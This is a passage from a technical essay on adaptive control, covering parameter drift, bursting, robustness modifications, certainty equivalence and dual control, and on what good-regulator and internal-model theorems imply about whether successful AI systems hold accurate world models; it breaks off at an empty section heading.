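Continued adaptation does not remove the problem entirely, because the true parameters can change while nothing excites them. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, constructs such a case. The estimator receives rich data and converges. The regressor then goes to zero, and the true parameters move slowly from one end of their permitted range to the other, which the estimator cannot detect. When the regressor returns, pointing in the direction of the change, the prediction error jumps to the size of the regressor times the width of the range. Making the parameters change more slowly does not reduce this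 peak, since the regressor can stay at zero for longer.

### Convergence without a guaranteed rate

After the switch, two active frequencies excite both coefficients, so the errors decay exponentially near the correct values. Without excitation, exponential decay is not guaranteed. The bounded regressor that made the table's error shrink only like $1/t$ is an extreme case, but lack of excitation is common. *Adaptive Control With Exponential Regulation in the Absence of Persistent Excitation* (2016) notes that the most common goal in control engineering is to hold a constant set point, where persistent excitation is typically absent.

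Even a reference signal that excites every parameter does not guarantee a uniform exponential rate. Jenkins and colleagues study a plant with one unknown parameter, whose output $x$ should follow a constant reference of 3:

$$\dot x=-(1-\tilde\theta)\,x+3,\qquad \dot{\tilde\theta}=-x\,(x-3).$$

A constant signal is rich enough to identify one parameter, but the regressor is $x$ itself, and a large negative $\tilde\theta$ holds $x$ close to zero. The estimate then moves slowly because the parameter error suppresses the signal needed to correct it. In their simulations, starting parameter errors of $-2$, $-4$ and $-8$ gave settling times (to 5% of the initial distance) of 5.37, 5.62 and 8.19. If convergence were exponential at a uniform rate, these times would not keep growing with the initial error.

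Larger errors take much longer to correct. If $\tilde\theta=-P$, then $x$ quickly settles near $3/(1+P)$, and $P$ shrinks at a rate of about $9P/(1+P)^2$. Halving an error of 8 takes about 3.6 units of time, and halving an error of 80 about 276. Jenkins and colleagues also tested a modified design that feeds the tracking error back into the reference model to smooth the response. This design took 12.74 units of time to settle from the largest starting error, longer than the original design took.

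The regulation error can nevertheless converge exponentially without excitation if the controller's gains change with time. Take the plant $\dot x=\theta x+u$ with $\theta$ unknown, and let

$$u=-(k+\lambda+\hat\theta)\,x,\qquad \dot{\hat\theta}=g\,\exp(2\lambda t)\,x^2 .$$

The magnified state $z=\exp(\lambda t)\,x$ obeys $\dot z=-(k+\tilde\theta)z$, and the function $V=\tfrac12z^2+\tilde\theta^2/(2g)$ has the derivative $-kz^2$. So $z$ stays bounded, and $x$ therefore shrinks at least as fast as $\exp(-\lambda t)$. The integral of $z^2$ is finite, so the estimate converges, though not necessarily to the true value. *Adaptive Control With Exponential Regulation in the Absence of Persistent Excitation* proves the same result for general classes of linear and nonlinear plants: regulation is exponential, but the estimate may converge to a wrong constant. *Adaptive Control with Global Exponential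 Stability for Parameter-Varying Nonlinear Systems* (2022) extends exponential regulation to plants with changing parameters.

In *Exponentially Stable Adaptive Control Under Semi-PE Condition*, Glushchenko and Lastochkin (2022) obtain exponential tracking when the regressor excites only some directions. Their estimates converge to values indistinguishable from the true ones.

Regulation therefore need not be slow, even without identifying the exosystem. In the example above, however, the adaptation gain grows without limit, and the rule would multiply sensor noise of constant size by $\exp(2\lambda t)$.

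### Drift in the Rohrs counterexamples

Noise and unmodelled dynamics raise a more serious difficulty, because the Lyapunov argument assumes that the error equations are exact. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how badly standard designs can fail without this assumption. The designer's model of their plant is $2/(s+1)$, but the actual plant is

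$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The extra factor is close to one at low frequencies and adds a lag at high ones. The control law is $u=k_rr+k_yy$, and the controller adapts both gains. For fixed gains, the loop becomes unstable once $k_y$ falls below about $-17$, whereas the designer's model would remain stable at any negative value. They ran these simulations from $k_y=-0.65$, which is well inside the stable range:

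| Reference $r$ | Disturbance at the output | Length of run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3+1.85\sin16.1t$ | none | 20 s | unstable |
| $0.3+2\sin8t$ | none | 20 s | no instability |
| 2 | $0.5\sin16.1t$ | 72 s | unstable |
| 2 | $0.5\sin8t$ | 560 s | slow drift, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | 1,120 s | slow drift, then unstable |

The plant's lag reaches half a cycle at 16.1 radians per second, so an adaptive correction at this frequency has the wrong sign and increases the error it should reduce.

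The last two runs fail through a different mechanism, which is easiest to see in the one with zero reference. There the tracking error is $y$ and the adaptation rule is $\dot k_y=-y^2$, so the gain decreases whenever $y$ is nonzero. This controller has no integrator, so the constant disturbance leaves $y=3/(1-2k_y)$. Substituting this into the rule shows that $k_y$ takes about 800 seconds to reach $-17$. Over that time $y$ falls from 1.3 to 0.09, so regulation keeps improving as the loop approaches instability.

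A weaker disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. If the constant disturbance were 0.3 instead of 3, the drift would take about 22 hours. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should consider these algorithms only where a known stable controller, or some other safety net, can take over.

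Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. Karl Johan Åström, replying in a commentary printed with the original paper, traced the drift to the reference signal. Under a constant reference, the two gains can lie anywhere on a line, as in Boyd and Sastry's example, and disturbances push them along it. A sinusoidal reference would prevent this if it is strong enough and its frequency is low enough for the designer's model to be accurate. On the principle "don't fit a model to bad data", Åström also recommended monitoring the excitation and, when it is poor, either adding a perturbation or switching off adaptation.

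This explains the drift under constant references, but excitation does not always keep the loop stable. The reference at 16.1 radians per second is rich enough to identify two parameters and still destabilises the loop. Rohrs and colleagues therefore regard excitation as one side of a delicate trade-off. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) trace the problem to the stability proofs' assumption of strict positive realness, a property that small neglected time constants can destroy. They say the resulting slow instability does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

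### Bursts

The instability that drift causes can be temporary. An adaptive loop can run quietly for a long time, oscillate violently for a moment and then become quiet again, which is called *bursting*. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), by Brian Anderson, attributes bursting to insufficient excitation.

The cycle starts with successful regulation, when the signals are nearly constant. Some parameter directions then receive no excitation, and noise moves the estimates along them. The output hardly changes until the estimates reach values that make the feedback loop unstable. The signals then grow and oscillate, which excites the neglected directions. Because the signals are now large compared with the noise, adaptation quickly moves the estimates back to stabilising values. The oscillation dies out, the excitation disappears, and the drift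 starts again.

Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives an example that needs no noise. The plant and controller are

$$y_{t+1}=\theta_0y_t+a+u_t,\qquad u_t=-\hat\theta_ty_t+1 ,$$

and the target output is 1. The controller's model omits the constant $a$. While $y$ stays at 1, an estimate of $\theta_0+a$ accounts perfectly for the data, since the constant and the coefficient then have the same effect. With $\theta_0=1.5$ and $a=0.9$, the estimate settles at 2.4 and the output is exactly right.

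The wrong estimate does affect stability, because a small deviation from the target is multiplied by about $\theta_0-\hat\theta=-a$ at each step. When $a$ is 0.9, the deviation alternates in sign and dies out slowly. With Åström's adaptation gain, the equilibrium becomes unstable when $a$ exceeds about 0.95. The alternation in $y$ then grows, which makes it possible to distinguish the effect of the coefficient from that of the constant. The estimate drops towards 1.5, where the loop is well damped. Once $y$ is steady again, the estimate slowly rises, and in Åström's simulation the bursts of oscillation recur.

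Espana and Praly (1993) treat such intermittent bursts as a problem in nonlinear dynamics, where sensitivity to initial conditions and even chaos can play a part.

A better estimator would not remove the risk. Tsakalis considers any algorithm that converges to the true parameters $\theta$ on clean, persistently exciting data. Choose a wrong value $\theta'$ and a persistently exciting regressor so small that $\phi^T(\theta'-\theta)$ never exceeds a given bound, and let the disturbance equal this product. The measured signal is then

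$$\phi^T\theta+\phi^T(\theta'-\theta)=\phi^T\theta' ,$$

which is precisely what a plant with parameters $\theta'$ would produce without a disturbance. The algorithm therefore converges to $\theta'$. If the regressor later becomes large, the prediction error is large too, however small the bound on the disturbance was.

Tsakalis also simulates this in a control loop. For 85 seconds the reference is weak, and a disturbance of at most 0.5 makes the plant look like a different one. One controller gain, whose correct value is $-1$, drifts towards 4. The disturbance then stops, and the reference becomes ten times stronger for 15 seconds. The loop is unstable at the learned gain, and a large burst occurs at the start of each 15-second period.

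### What the remedies give up

A *dead zone* stops adaptation while the error is below a threshold. In the Rohrs simulation with a constant disturbance of 3, a threshold of 0.5 would stop $k_y$ at $-2.5$, far from the limit of $-17$. A threshold below 0.086 would not help, because $k_y$ would reach the limit first. The designer therefore needs a bound on the disturbance and must accept an error as large as the threshold. A dead zone can also prevent useful learning. With a threshold of 0.5, the regulator that had settled on frequencies 2 and 1 might never adjust to the new sinusoid, because the resulting error of $\tfrac13$ is below the threshold. In Tsakalis's simulation, a dead zone greatly reduced the bursts but left a peak error close to 2 when the reference was strong.

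*Leakage*, also called the $\sigma$-modification, adds a term $-\sigma\hat\theta$ to the adaptation rule, which pulls each estimate towards zero. *Regret Analysis* (2025) notes that gradient descent produces the same term when the loss includes an L2 penalty on the parameters. In the Rohrs example, $\sigma=0.1$ also holds $k_y$ at $-2.5$. According to *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (2025), leakage is the only standard modification of the adaptation rule that does not require a known bound on the parameters.

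However, leakage also pulls correct estimates away from their true values. Suppose one steady force acts on the machine table, with $k=3$, $g=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$. The estimate then settles at 77% of its true value, and an error of about 8% of the force remains even without noise. This error depends on the unknown parameter, so the designer cannot calculate it in advance. A variant called the *e-modification* makes leakage proportional to the size of the error, so the leakage fades as regulation succeeds. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) warns that the e-modification may perform poorly under large oscillating disturbances.

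*Projection* confines the estimates to a set chosen in advance. If the set contains the true parameters, exact regulation remains possible without disturbances. But the estimates can still drift within the set, and if it includes destabilising values, bursts can occur, as they did in Tsakalis's simulation. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a projection algorithm to solve the problem of unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure.

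The better remedy depends on what the designer knows. Sanei and French compare worst-case transient performance for scalar plants and find that a dead zone outperforms projection when the disturbance bound is known and the prior range for the parameter is wide enough. Tsakalis combines projection with a second estimator that uses a known noise bound to shrink the permitted set during operation. In his simulation, this limited the later bursts and still let the error converge to zero whenever the disturbance was absent. His method does not protect against bursts when the plant changes with time.

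A controller can also avoid drift without estimating the parameters at all. Karafyllis and Krstic (2023), in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain*, adapt a single feedback gain, which increases only while the state lies outside a target region. They prove that the gain stays bounded and that the state ends up in the region. The designer chooses the region's size and does not need to know bounds on the disturbance or the parameters. The input must be able to act directly against the disturbance and the parameters' effects. The gain never decreases, and the design does not aim for zero error.

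A *probing signal* addresses the lack of excitation directly. It must be strong enough to outweigh the disturbance, and its frequencies must lie where the designer's model is accurate. Such a signal keeps the estimates of the plant's parameters near their correct values. It would not have prepared the regulator for the sinusoid at 3, because no control input can excite a silent oscillator in the exosystem.

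## How a controller's own actions can hide its errors

A controller's input affects the plant but cannot make the exosystem's signal any richer. The data about the plant therefore depend on what the controller does, and a controller that works well may never produce the data that would show its model of the plant to be wrong.

### A wrong model with correct predictions

Take a plant that moves in discrete steps,

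$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t+e_{t+1},$$

with true coefficients $a=2$ and $b=1$. The noise $e$ has mean zero and is independent from step to step. The controller should hold $x$ at zero. The best input is $u=-2x$, which cancels everything predictable and leaves $x_{t+1}=e_{t+1}$.

Suppose the controller's estimates are $\hat a=4$ and $\hat b=2$, and that it computes its input as if they were true, a design principle called *certainty equivalence*. It applies $u=-2x$ to make $4x+2u$ zero, and this is exactly the right input. The model predicts that the next state will be zero on average, and it is. No statistical test on these data can distinguish the estimates from the true values, however long the run.

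The noise keeps $x$ moving, but the regressor $(x,u)$ is always a multiple of $(1,-2)$, so every pair of estimates of the form $(2\kappa,\kappa)$ fits the data equally well. The controller could resolve this ambiguity by changing its gain, unlike the ambiguity that a silent oscillator leaves. For example, under $u=-1.5x$, the wrong model predicts a next state of $x$, while the true average is $0.5x$.

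Polderman (1989), in *Adaptive control & identification*, gives a noise-free version. The true coefficients are $(1,1)$, but the controller assumes $(2,2)$. Its first input brings the output to zero in one step. The input and output then stay at zero, so the plant produces no further information and the error is never detected.

### A new target

If the target for $x$ changes from 0 to 1, the correct input is $u=1-2x$. With the estimates 4 and 2, the controller solves $4x+2u=1$ and applies $u=0.5-2x$, so the state averages 0.5 instead of 1.

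In general, a controller with the estimates $(2\kappa,\kappa)$ reaches $1/\kappa$ times the target. With the estimates $-2$ and $-1$, it would settle around $-1$, on the wrong side of zero. Performance at the old target does not reveal this error, because all these controllers apply the same input there.

If an engineer has frozen the estimates, the state stays at half the target. If the controller is still adapting, it can use this error to correct its estimates, because the model predicted that the state would be 1. The regressor is now $(x,\,0.5-2x)$, which no longer stays on one line through the origin as noise moves $x$, so only the true coefficients make the model's predictions correct at the new target. This is also a reason to test agents on many goals. Kumar and Praly (1987) prove more generally that, in adaptive tracking with random disturbances, the estimates converge to the true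 values with probability one if the reference trajectory is rich enough for the number of coefficients in the model. Their controllers achieve the smallest possible average squared tracking error whether or not the reference is that rich.

### Self-tuning regulators

The example with the estimates 4 and 2 starts from a convenient mistake, but Åström and Wittenmark (1973) showed in *On Self-Tuning Regulators* that adaptation can lead to such mistakes by itself. Their algorithm fits a model by least squares and uses it to compute the *minimum variance* regulator, which minimizes the variance of the output. They showed that, for a general linear plant with constant unknown parameters and random disturbances, if the estimates converge, the resulting control law is the one a designer who knew the true parameters would compute. They call this somewhat surprising because the least squares estimates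 are biased.

Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, works through a case with one estimate. The plant is

$$y_{t+1}+ay_t=bu_t+e_{t+1}+ce_t,\qquad |c|<1 ,$$

so each random shock also affects the following step. The controller's model ignores this and sets $b$ to one:

$$y_{t+1}+\hat a y_t=u_t .$$

The controller applies $u_t=\hat a y_t$, and the model then predicts an output of zero at every step. Its prediction error is therefore the output itself. Least squares can settle only when the prediction error is uncorrelated with the regressor $y_t$, which here means that successive outputs are uncorrelated. In a stable loop this happens at just one value,

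$$\hat a=\frac{a-c}{b},$$

and this is exactly the minimum variance gain. With $a=-0.5$, $b=1$ and $c=0.3$, for instance, the estimate of $a$ would converge to $-0.8$. The estimate is wrong as a value for $a$, but the controller needs only the gain, and for that it is right. In Åström's simulation, also with $a=-0.5$, the regulator was very close to the minimum loss after 50 steps.

Neither result guarantees that the estimates converge. Åström credits Ljung and Wittenmark with a separate stability theorem for this type of regulator. The theorem assumes a minimum-phase plant, a known delay and a known value for one of the model's coefficients. The regulators nevertheless worked well in industrial use. By 1975 one had steered a supertanker for more than a year, and Polderman reports that another raised the throughput of an ore crusher from 77% to 91% of capacity.

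In *Adaptive control with the stochastic approximation algorithm*, Becker, Kumar and Wei (1985) studied where the estimates go under a simpler estimator that uses each sample once. If no lower-order controller also achieves minimum variance, the estimates converge to a random multiple of the true parameter vector. This limit differs from the true vector with positive probability, and in some cases with probability one. If such a controller does exist, they prove only that the control law approaches a minimum variance law in a time-averaged sense.

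A short calculation for the plant with coefficients 2 and 1 shows where the random multiple comes from. Write $\phi=(x_t,u_t)$ for the regressor and $\hat\theta=(\hat a,\hat b)$ for the estimates. The estimator moves $\hat\theta$ along $\phi$ by an amount proportional to the prediction error. But the controller has chosen $u_t$ so that $\hat a x_t+\hat b u_t=0$, so $\phi$ is perpendicular to $\hat\theta$. By Pythagoras' theorem, each update can only make $\hat\theta$ longer. Its direction approaches that of $(2,1)$, which gives the right gain, but its final length depends on the starting point and the noise. If $\hat\theta$ starts at $(4,2)$, it is already longer than $(2,1)$ and can never reach it.

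### When the wrong model costs performance

In these examples the controller does as well as if it had the true parameters, but Polderman's example of two slot machines shows that this is not always so. A gambler plays each machine ten times and from then on always plays the one with the higher average payout so far. If the machines pay one dollar with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, there is about a 2.5% chance that the better machine pays nothing in its ten games while the other pays at least once. The gambler then plays the worse machine forever. The estimate for that machine becomes more accurate, but the estimate for the better one stays at zero because the gambler never plays it again.

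In *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, Borkar and Varaiya (1979) analysed such a procedure for a plant that jumps at random between states, with probabilities that depend on the control action and on an unknown parameter from a finite set. At each step the controller takes the parameter value that makes the observed history most likely and applies the control law designed for that value. They proved that the estimate converges to a value that gives the same transition probabilities as the true one under the control law then in use, though the two may give different probabilities under any other control law. As van Schuppen (1994) recounts in *Tuning of Gaussian Stochastic Control Systems*, earlier work had avoided this problem by assuming that only the true value could match the true probabilities under the control law in use.

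Whether the controller performs well at such a limit depends on the control objective. For the plant with coefficients $a$ and $b$, let $f$ be the gain that the controller computes from its estimates, so that $u=fx$. The data never contradict the estimates if

$$\hat a+\hat b f=a+bf .$$

Suppose first that the objective is *pole placement*, which here means shrinking the state by a chosen factor $\alpha$ at every step. The controller picks $f$ so that $\hat a+\hat bf=\alpha$. By the equation above, $a+bf=\alpha$ as well, so the plant behaves as intended even if both estimates are wrong. Polderman proves this for noise-free linear plants of any known order with one input and one output. With several inputs, more than one control law places the poles correctly, and he does not expect the result to hold.

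This argument fails if the objective also penalises the input. Let $a=b=1$, and let the controller minimise the sum over all steps of $x^2+2u^2$, a *linear-quadratic* (LQ) objective. The optimal gain is $-0.5$, which gives a sum of 2 when starting from $x=1$. Suppose the estimates are $\hat a=22/27$ and $\hat b=7/27$, which make the input look about a quarter as effective as it is. The optimal gain for these estimates is $-0.25$. This gain multiplies the state by 0.75 at each step in both the model and the plant, so every prediction is correct and $x$ tends to zero.

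| Gain | Cost according to the model | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (in use) | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| −0.5 (optimal) | 2.83 | 2.00 |

The controller's cost is 29% higher than necessary. Its model correctly predicts the cost of the current gain but overestimates the cost of the better gain, so the controller does not try it. Asymptotic regulation and correct predictions therefore do not guarantee that the control law is the best available.

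An LQ controller must almost always identify the plant correctly to be optimal. Polderman's *On the necessity of identifying the true parameter in adaptive LQ control* considers plants whose state the controller can measure. Many wrong models give the optimal gain, and many fit the closed-loop data, but except in degenerate cases only the true model does both. Van Schuppen finds the same division for plants with random disturbances, where minimum variance control and pole placement can succeed with wrong estimates but LQ control generally does not.

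One step in Polderman's proof also shows which errors can persist. If a model fits the data, the cost it predicts is the actual cost of running its controller on the real plant, which cannot be lower than the true optimum. A model that overestimates the lowest achievable cost may therefore persist, but the data will rule out one that underestimates it. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011) use this asymmetry in *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*. Their controller is based on the model with the lowest predicted cost among all those that fit the data to within statistical error.

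### Probing against performance

A controller can also gather the missing data by departing from the action computed from its model. Polderman shows that alternating the gain between $1$ and $-1$ identifies both coefficients of a first-order plant, because each gain gives a separate equation for $\hat a$ and $\hat b$. But an alternating gain does not serve the control objective. For the plant with coefficients 2 and 1, even a small change in the gain, from $-2$ to $-1.5$, raises the variance of $x$ by a third while it lasts.

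The alternative is to keep the gain and add a random probing signal $v$ to the input, which engineers also do to stop parameter drift. With $u=-2x+v$, the next state is $v+e$. If $v$ has variance $q$ and the noise $e$ has variance 1, probing for $T$ steps adds $Tq$ to the sum of squared errors. But $u$ is no longer an exact multiple of $x$, and the estimate $\hat b$ has a variance of about $1/(Tq)$.

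Suppose an engineer then freezes the estimates and runs the plant for another $T$ steps at the target 1. The state averages $1/\hat b$, so the squared error from the wrong estimate is about $1/(Tq)$ per step, or $1/q$ in all. The total price of probing and of the remaining ignorance is

$$Tq+\frac1q ,$$

which is smallest at $q=1/\sqrt T$, where it equals $2\sqrt T$. For $T=10{,}000$, the best probing signal raises the variance of the state by only 1%, and the total price is 200. Without probing, the controller with estimates 4 and 2 would pay 2,500 after the change of target. If the target never changes, however, the probing is pure loss, since the gain was right all along.

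The ideal controller would weigh these costs at every step. This is *dual control*, a term that Polderman traces to Feldbaum's papers of 1960 and 1961. Bernhardsson and Åström explain in *Adaptive Control* that the input must then provide information about the plant as well as control it. One can write down the equation for the optimal dual controller, but solving it is rarely practical because it requires what Åström calls "exorbitant calculations". Self-tuning regulators avoid these calculations by ignoring the value of information. Prandini's scheme in *A self-optimizing switching control scheme for uncertain ARMAX systems* is a compromise. It uses a fading probing signal, like Oveissi and Goel's, and still achieves the optimal long-run average cost.

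More recent work measures *regret*, the extra cost that a controller accumulates while learning, compared with one that has the true parameters from the start. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) studies LQ control of an unknown linear plant with random noise, and proves that in the worst case regret must grow at least like $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the length of the run. Certainty equivalence with random noise added to the input achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so more elaborate exploration could not improve the dependence on $T$ by more than those factors. The square root arises for much the same reason as in the calculation above, but no change of target is needed here, because the optimal LQ gain itself depends on the coefficients that closed-loop data leave undetermined.

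Regret can grow much more slowly if the designer already knows part of the model. Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, show that it can be held to a power of $\log T$ when the effect of the input is known but the rest of the plant's dynamics are not. In the first-order plant, this means that $b$ is known. The closed-loop data give $a+bf$, from which the controller can calculate $a$, so it needs no excitation beyond the noise already present. If $a$ is known and $b$ is not, the same calculation gives $b$ as long as the gain $f$ is not zero. When the optimal controller hardly uses the input, its data contain almost no information about the input's effect, and Cassel and colleagues prove that the $\sqrt T$ rate is again unavoidable in such degenerate cases.

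## The argument from successful behaviour to an accurate world model

The controller with the estimates 4 and 2 predicted correctly for as long as its target stayed at zero. An observer who had only its record would have had good reason to think that its model of the plant was accurate. People draw the same inference about AI systems. A *world model* is internal structure of an AI system that represents how its environment works and allows one to predict it. Usage varies: *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among the things that go by the name, and remarks that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can count as containing a model implicitly. The inference runs as follows:

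1. The system succeeds at its task.
2. Success of this kind requires a world model.
3. The model must be accurate, or the system would not succeed.
4. So the system has an accurate world model.

The argument can fail for regulators. If success means a small error, premise 2 is false, because high-gain feedback can keep the error small without any internal model. If success means zero error under a persistent sinusoid, an adaptive regulator needs an internal model, but the model only has to match the active frequencies, so premise 3 fails for the other frequencies.

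Premise 1 is ambiguous. It can mean that the system has succeeded under the conditions that happened to occur, or that it would succeed under every condition in some wide range. Past performance directly supports only the first reading, but the theorems with the strongest conclusions about a system's model assume the second.

### Every good regulator

The theorem most often cited for premise 2 comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. In their set-up, each state $s$ of the system has a fixed probability, the regulator responds to the state with an action $r$, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcome, a measure of unpredictability. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, $r=h(s)$. They call such a function a model.

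To prove it, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. In each state, therefore, all the actions of an optimal regulator lead to the same outcome, and it can always take the same one without changing the entropy. Conant and Ashby add that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex.

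This kind of model can contain very little. If the outcome depends only on the action, a constant function is optimal, so a regulator that always does the same thing counts as a model of any system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deny that a deterministic policy is meaningful evidence of a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof also assumes a regulator with perfect knowledge of the system's state, so copying the input to the output would count as a model. A low-entropy outcome can also be a bad one. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a regulator that does nothing and lets the streets fill with rubbish every time, which is perfectly predictable. Wentworth replied that one can define the outcome variable so that minimising its entropy maximises utility, but he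 agreed that the original proof does not cover this construction.

His repair changes the regulator's task. The regulator receives data $X$ about the system and stores a summary $M$ of them before it receives a second input $Y$, which determines the game it is playing. It then acts on $M$ and $Y$ alone. Suppose that it plays optimally and that $M$ holds no more information than this requires. Suppose also that the games are varied enough that, whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the system's states, at least one game calls for different play. Then $M$ is equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states given $X$.

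The proof has two parts. If two sets of data have the same implications, the same play is best for both, so a minimal summary does not distinguish between them. If their implications differ, the best play differs in at least one game, and because the regulator must summarise the data before it receives $Y$, its summary has to distinguish between them.

The plant with coefficients 2 and 1 shows how a variety of games can force the summary to keep more information. If the target is always zero, the summary only has to keep the ratio of the coefficients, but if $Y$ can also set the target to 1, it has to keep both coefficients.

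Wentworth's ideal regulator never plays suboptimally and stores nothing unnecessary. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* works with noisy dependencies between the system, the regulator and the outcome. A second commenter on Wentworth's post suggests a weaker version for neural networks, in which a network will store the aspects of its environment that have mattered to its performance so far, since training data will rarely be varied enough to make every aspect relevant. This version is a conjecture, but it seems more realistic.

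In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the good regulator theorem that holds for every regulator in a deterministic, discrete-time setting. In their theory, an observer assigns each internal state of the regulator a "belief", which is a set of possible environment states. When new sensor readings arrive, the beliefs must change as a reasoner's would, except that the reasoner may forget some of what the readings imply.

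A thermostat is a simple case. Suppose the heater raises the temperature by one degree per step when on, and the room cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 20 degrees or below and off at 22 or above. Once the cycle is running, the temperature is 20 or 21 whenever the heater is on, and 21 or 22 whenever it is off. An observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the temperature is 20 or 21.

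Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret a regulator as having beliefs about its environment whenever the regulator can keep the system within acceptable states indefinitely. This is true even of a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore a single belief that never changes. They call the doorstop's model trivial, and they stress that a model in their sense depends on the observer's interpretation as much as on the system.

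Their theorem does not single out the true environment, either. If a regulator would work in two environments, an observer can attribute a model of either one to it. An internal model that has settled on the frequencies 2 and 1 would work equally well for an exosystem with frequencies 2 and 3 and for one with frequencies 2 and 1, as long as only frequency 2 is active. So premise 2 holds for all regulators on this definition, which is why it provides little information about any one of them.

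### Signal detection in place of robustness

A system whose output is zero for every input regulates perfectly but contains nothing that could generate the input, so a theorem that infers an internal model from regulation needs a condition to exclude such trivial cases. The internal model principle requires regulation to survive changes in the plant. Sontag wanted a theorem for biology, where it is hard to check whether a cell would still regulate after arbitrary changes to its wiring. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (Sontag, 2003) requires instead that the output respond to sudden changes in the input before it returns to zero. Formally, there must be a derivative of the output, the same one in every state, that depends directly on the input's current value.

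The theorem covers smooth single-input, single-output systems in which the input enters linearly. The exosystem's motion must keep returning close to where it started, as constants and sinusoids do. Nonlinear systems must also meet two technical conditions. If all signals stay bounded and the output $y$ tends to zero for every signal of the exosystem, a change of coordinates reveals a subsystem that can generate all of those signals and whose only input is $y$.

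For linear systems, the proof comes down to dividing polynomials. With the integrator controller, the machine table responds to a force $d$ according to

$$v=\frac{s}{s^2+2s+g}\,d .$$

A constant force leaves no error because the numerator is zero at $s=0$. The denominator equals $(s+2)s+g$, so the same equation reads

$$v=\frac1{s+2}\left(d-\frac gs\,v\right),$$

and $g/s$ is an integrator with the input $v$. In general, every zero of the numerator reappears as a generator in the feedback path.

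Sontag's biological example is the bacterium *E. coli*, whose receptor activity returns to its usual level after a lasting change in the concentration of a chemical outside the cell. In the model he uses, the total concentration of receptors acts as an integrator because it changes at a rate proportional to the activity's deviation from that level.

The theorem does not divide the system into plant and controller, so the model can be in either. In the example of the do-nothing controller, the plant obeys $\dot x=-x+w$ and the error is $e=x-w$, so $\dot x=-e$ and the plant's own state is the integrator. (The target enters this error directly, which Sontag's set-up does not allow, but the algebra is the same.) An AI system's success may therefore depend on regularities in the environment that the system does not represent.

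The theorem shows that the system can generate the signals to which it adapts, but it does not determine the value of any estimate. An adaptive internal model can generate such signals for every frequency in a band when its estimates are counted among its states.

### Agents that withstand many changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) models the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which combines a graph of causes and effects with a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. The environment then changes through *local interventions*, each of which replaces a variable's value with a function of that value, or through random mixtures of these interventions. The agent receives a description of the change but cannot retrain.

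If the agent's decisions are optimal under every such mixture, then for almost all environments they determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If the agent falls short of the optimum by at most $\delta$, its decisions determine an approximate model. For small $\delta$, the bound on the model's errors grows in proportion to $\delta$, and the model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, a causal model of the environment is enough to find good decisions under these changes.

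A small example shows how decisions can reveal a probability. An inspector accepts or rejects sealed parts, of which an unknown fraction $p$ is defective, and earns one unit for each correct decision. If accepting every part is optimal, we know only that $p$ is at most one half. If someone then damages a randomly chosen fraction $q$ of the parts and tells the inspector $q$, the fraction of defective parts becomes $q+(1-q)p$, and an optimal inspector starts to reject when this exceeds one half. If the switch comes at $q=\tfrac38$, then $p=0.2$. Optimal behaviour over a continuous range of conditions therefore determines $p$ exactly.

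The words "almost all" exclude environments with a special coincidence. For example, suppose the utility is the sum of the decision and a variable $Y$, and another variable changes the spread of $Y$ but not its mean. Changing the other variable never affects the best decision, so the decisions cannot reveal it.

A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the variables on which the utility depends. This condition suits a classifier but excludes every control problem, including regulation. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to control problems, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, makes this extension. The 2026 paper also treats the harder case in which the agent is not told how the environment has changed and must maintain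 a joint belief about the state and the change.

The theorem says that broad success implies an accurate model, but it does not imply that training will produce either. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not identify the causal model, the agent cannot learn it and therefore cannot generalise this widely. For instance, data on features and labels generally do not determine whether the labels cause the features or the reverse, but the two possibilities require different predictions once someone intervenes on the labels.

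### Agents that reach many goals

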